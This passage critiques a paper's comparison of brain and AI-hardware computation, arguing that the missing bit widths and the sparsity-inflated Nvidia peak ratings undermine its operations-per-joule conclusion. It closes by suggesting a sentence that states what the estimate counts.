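Sharma warns that such counts are uncertain by at least a factor of ten in either direction and treats them as a rough yardstick. But the paper doesn't specify a bit width for the brain's operations, and the hardware it compares them with performs four times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16, by Nvidia's ratings. It also refers to Nvidia's doubled peak speeds, which count skipped multiplications by zero, whereas an estimate based on spike arrivals doesn't count inactive synapses.

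Omitting the conversion can reverse a conclusion. Sharma reports that the brain performs between 5×10^13 and 5×10^15 operations per joule, far more than the 10^12 the paper assumes for working AI hardware. Sharma also says that a decade of progress hasn't changed this ranking. But if the brain performs 10^14 operations per second on 20 watts, it performs 5×10^12 per joule. This is only five times the assumed hardware figure and less than the 9×10^12 that Nvidia's ratings imply for its B200 chip at 4 bits.

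One sentence beside the number would prevent most of these problems. For the first calculation in this comparison, it could be, "The estimate is 10^14 8-bit additions per second for 10^14 synapses at one spike per second, including only spike arrivals and not neuron updates or learning."
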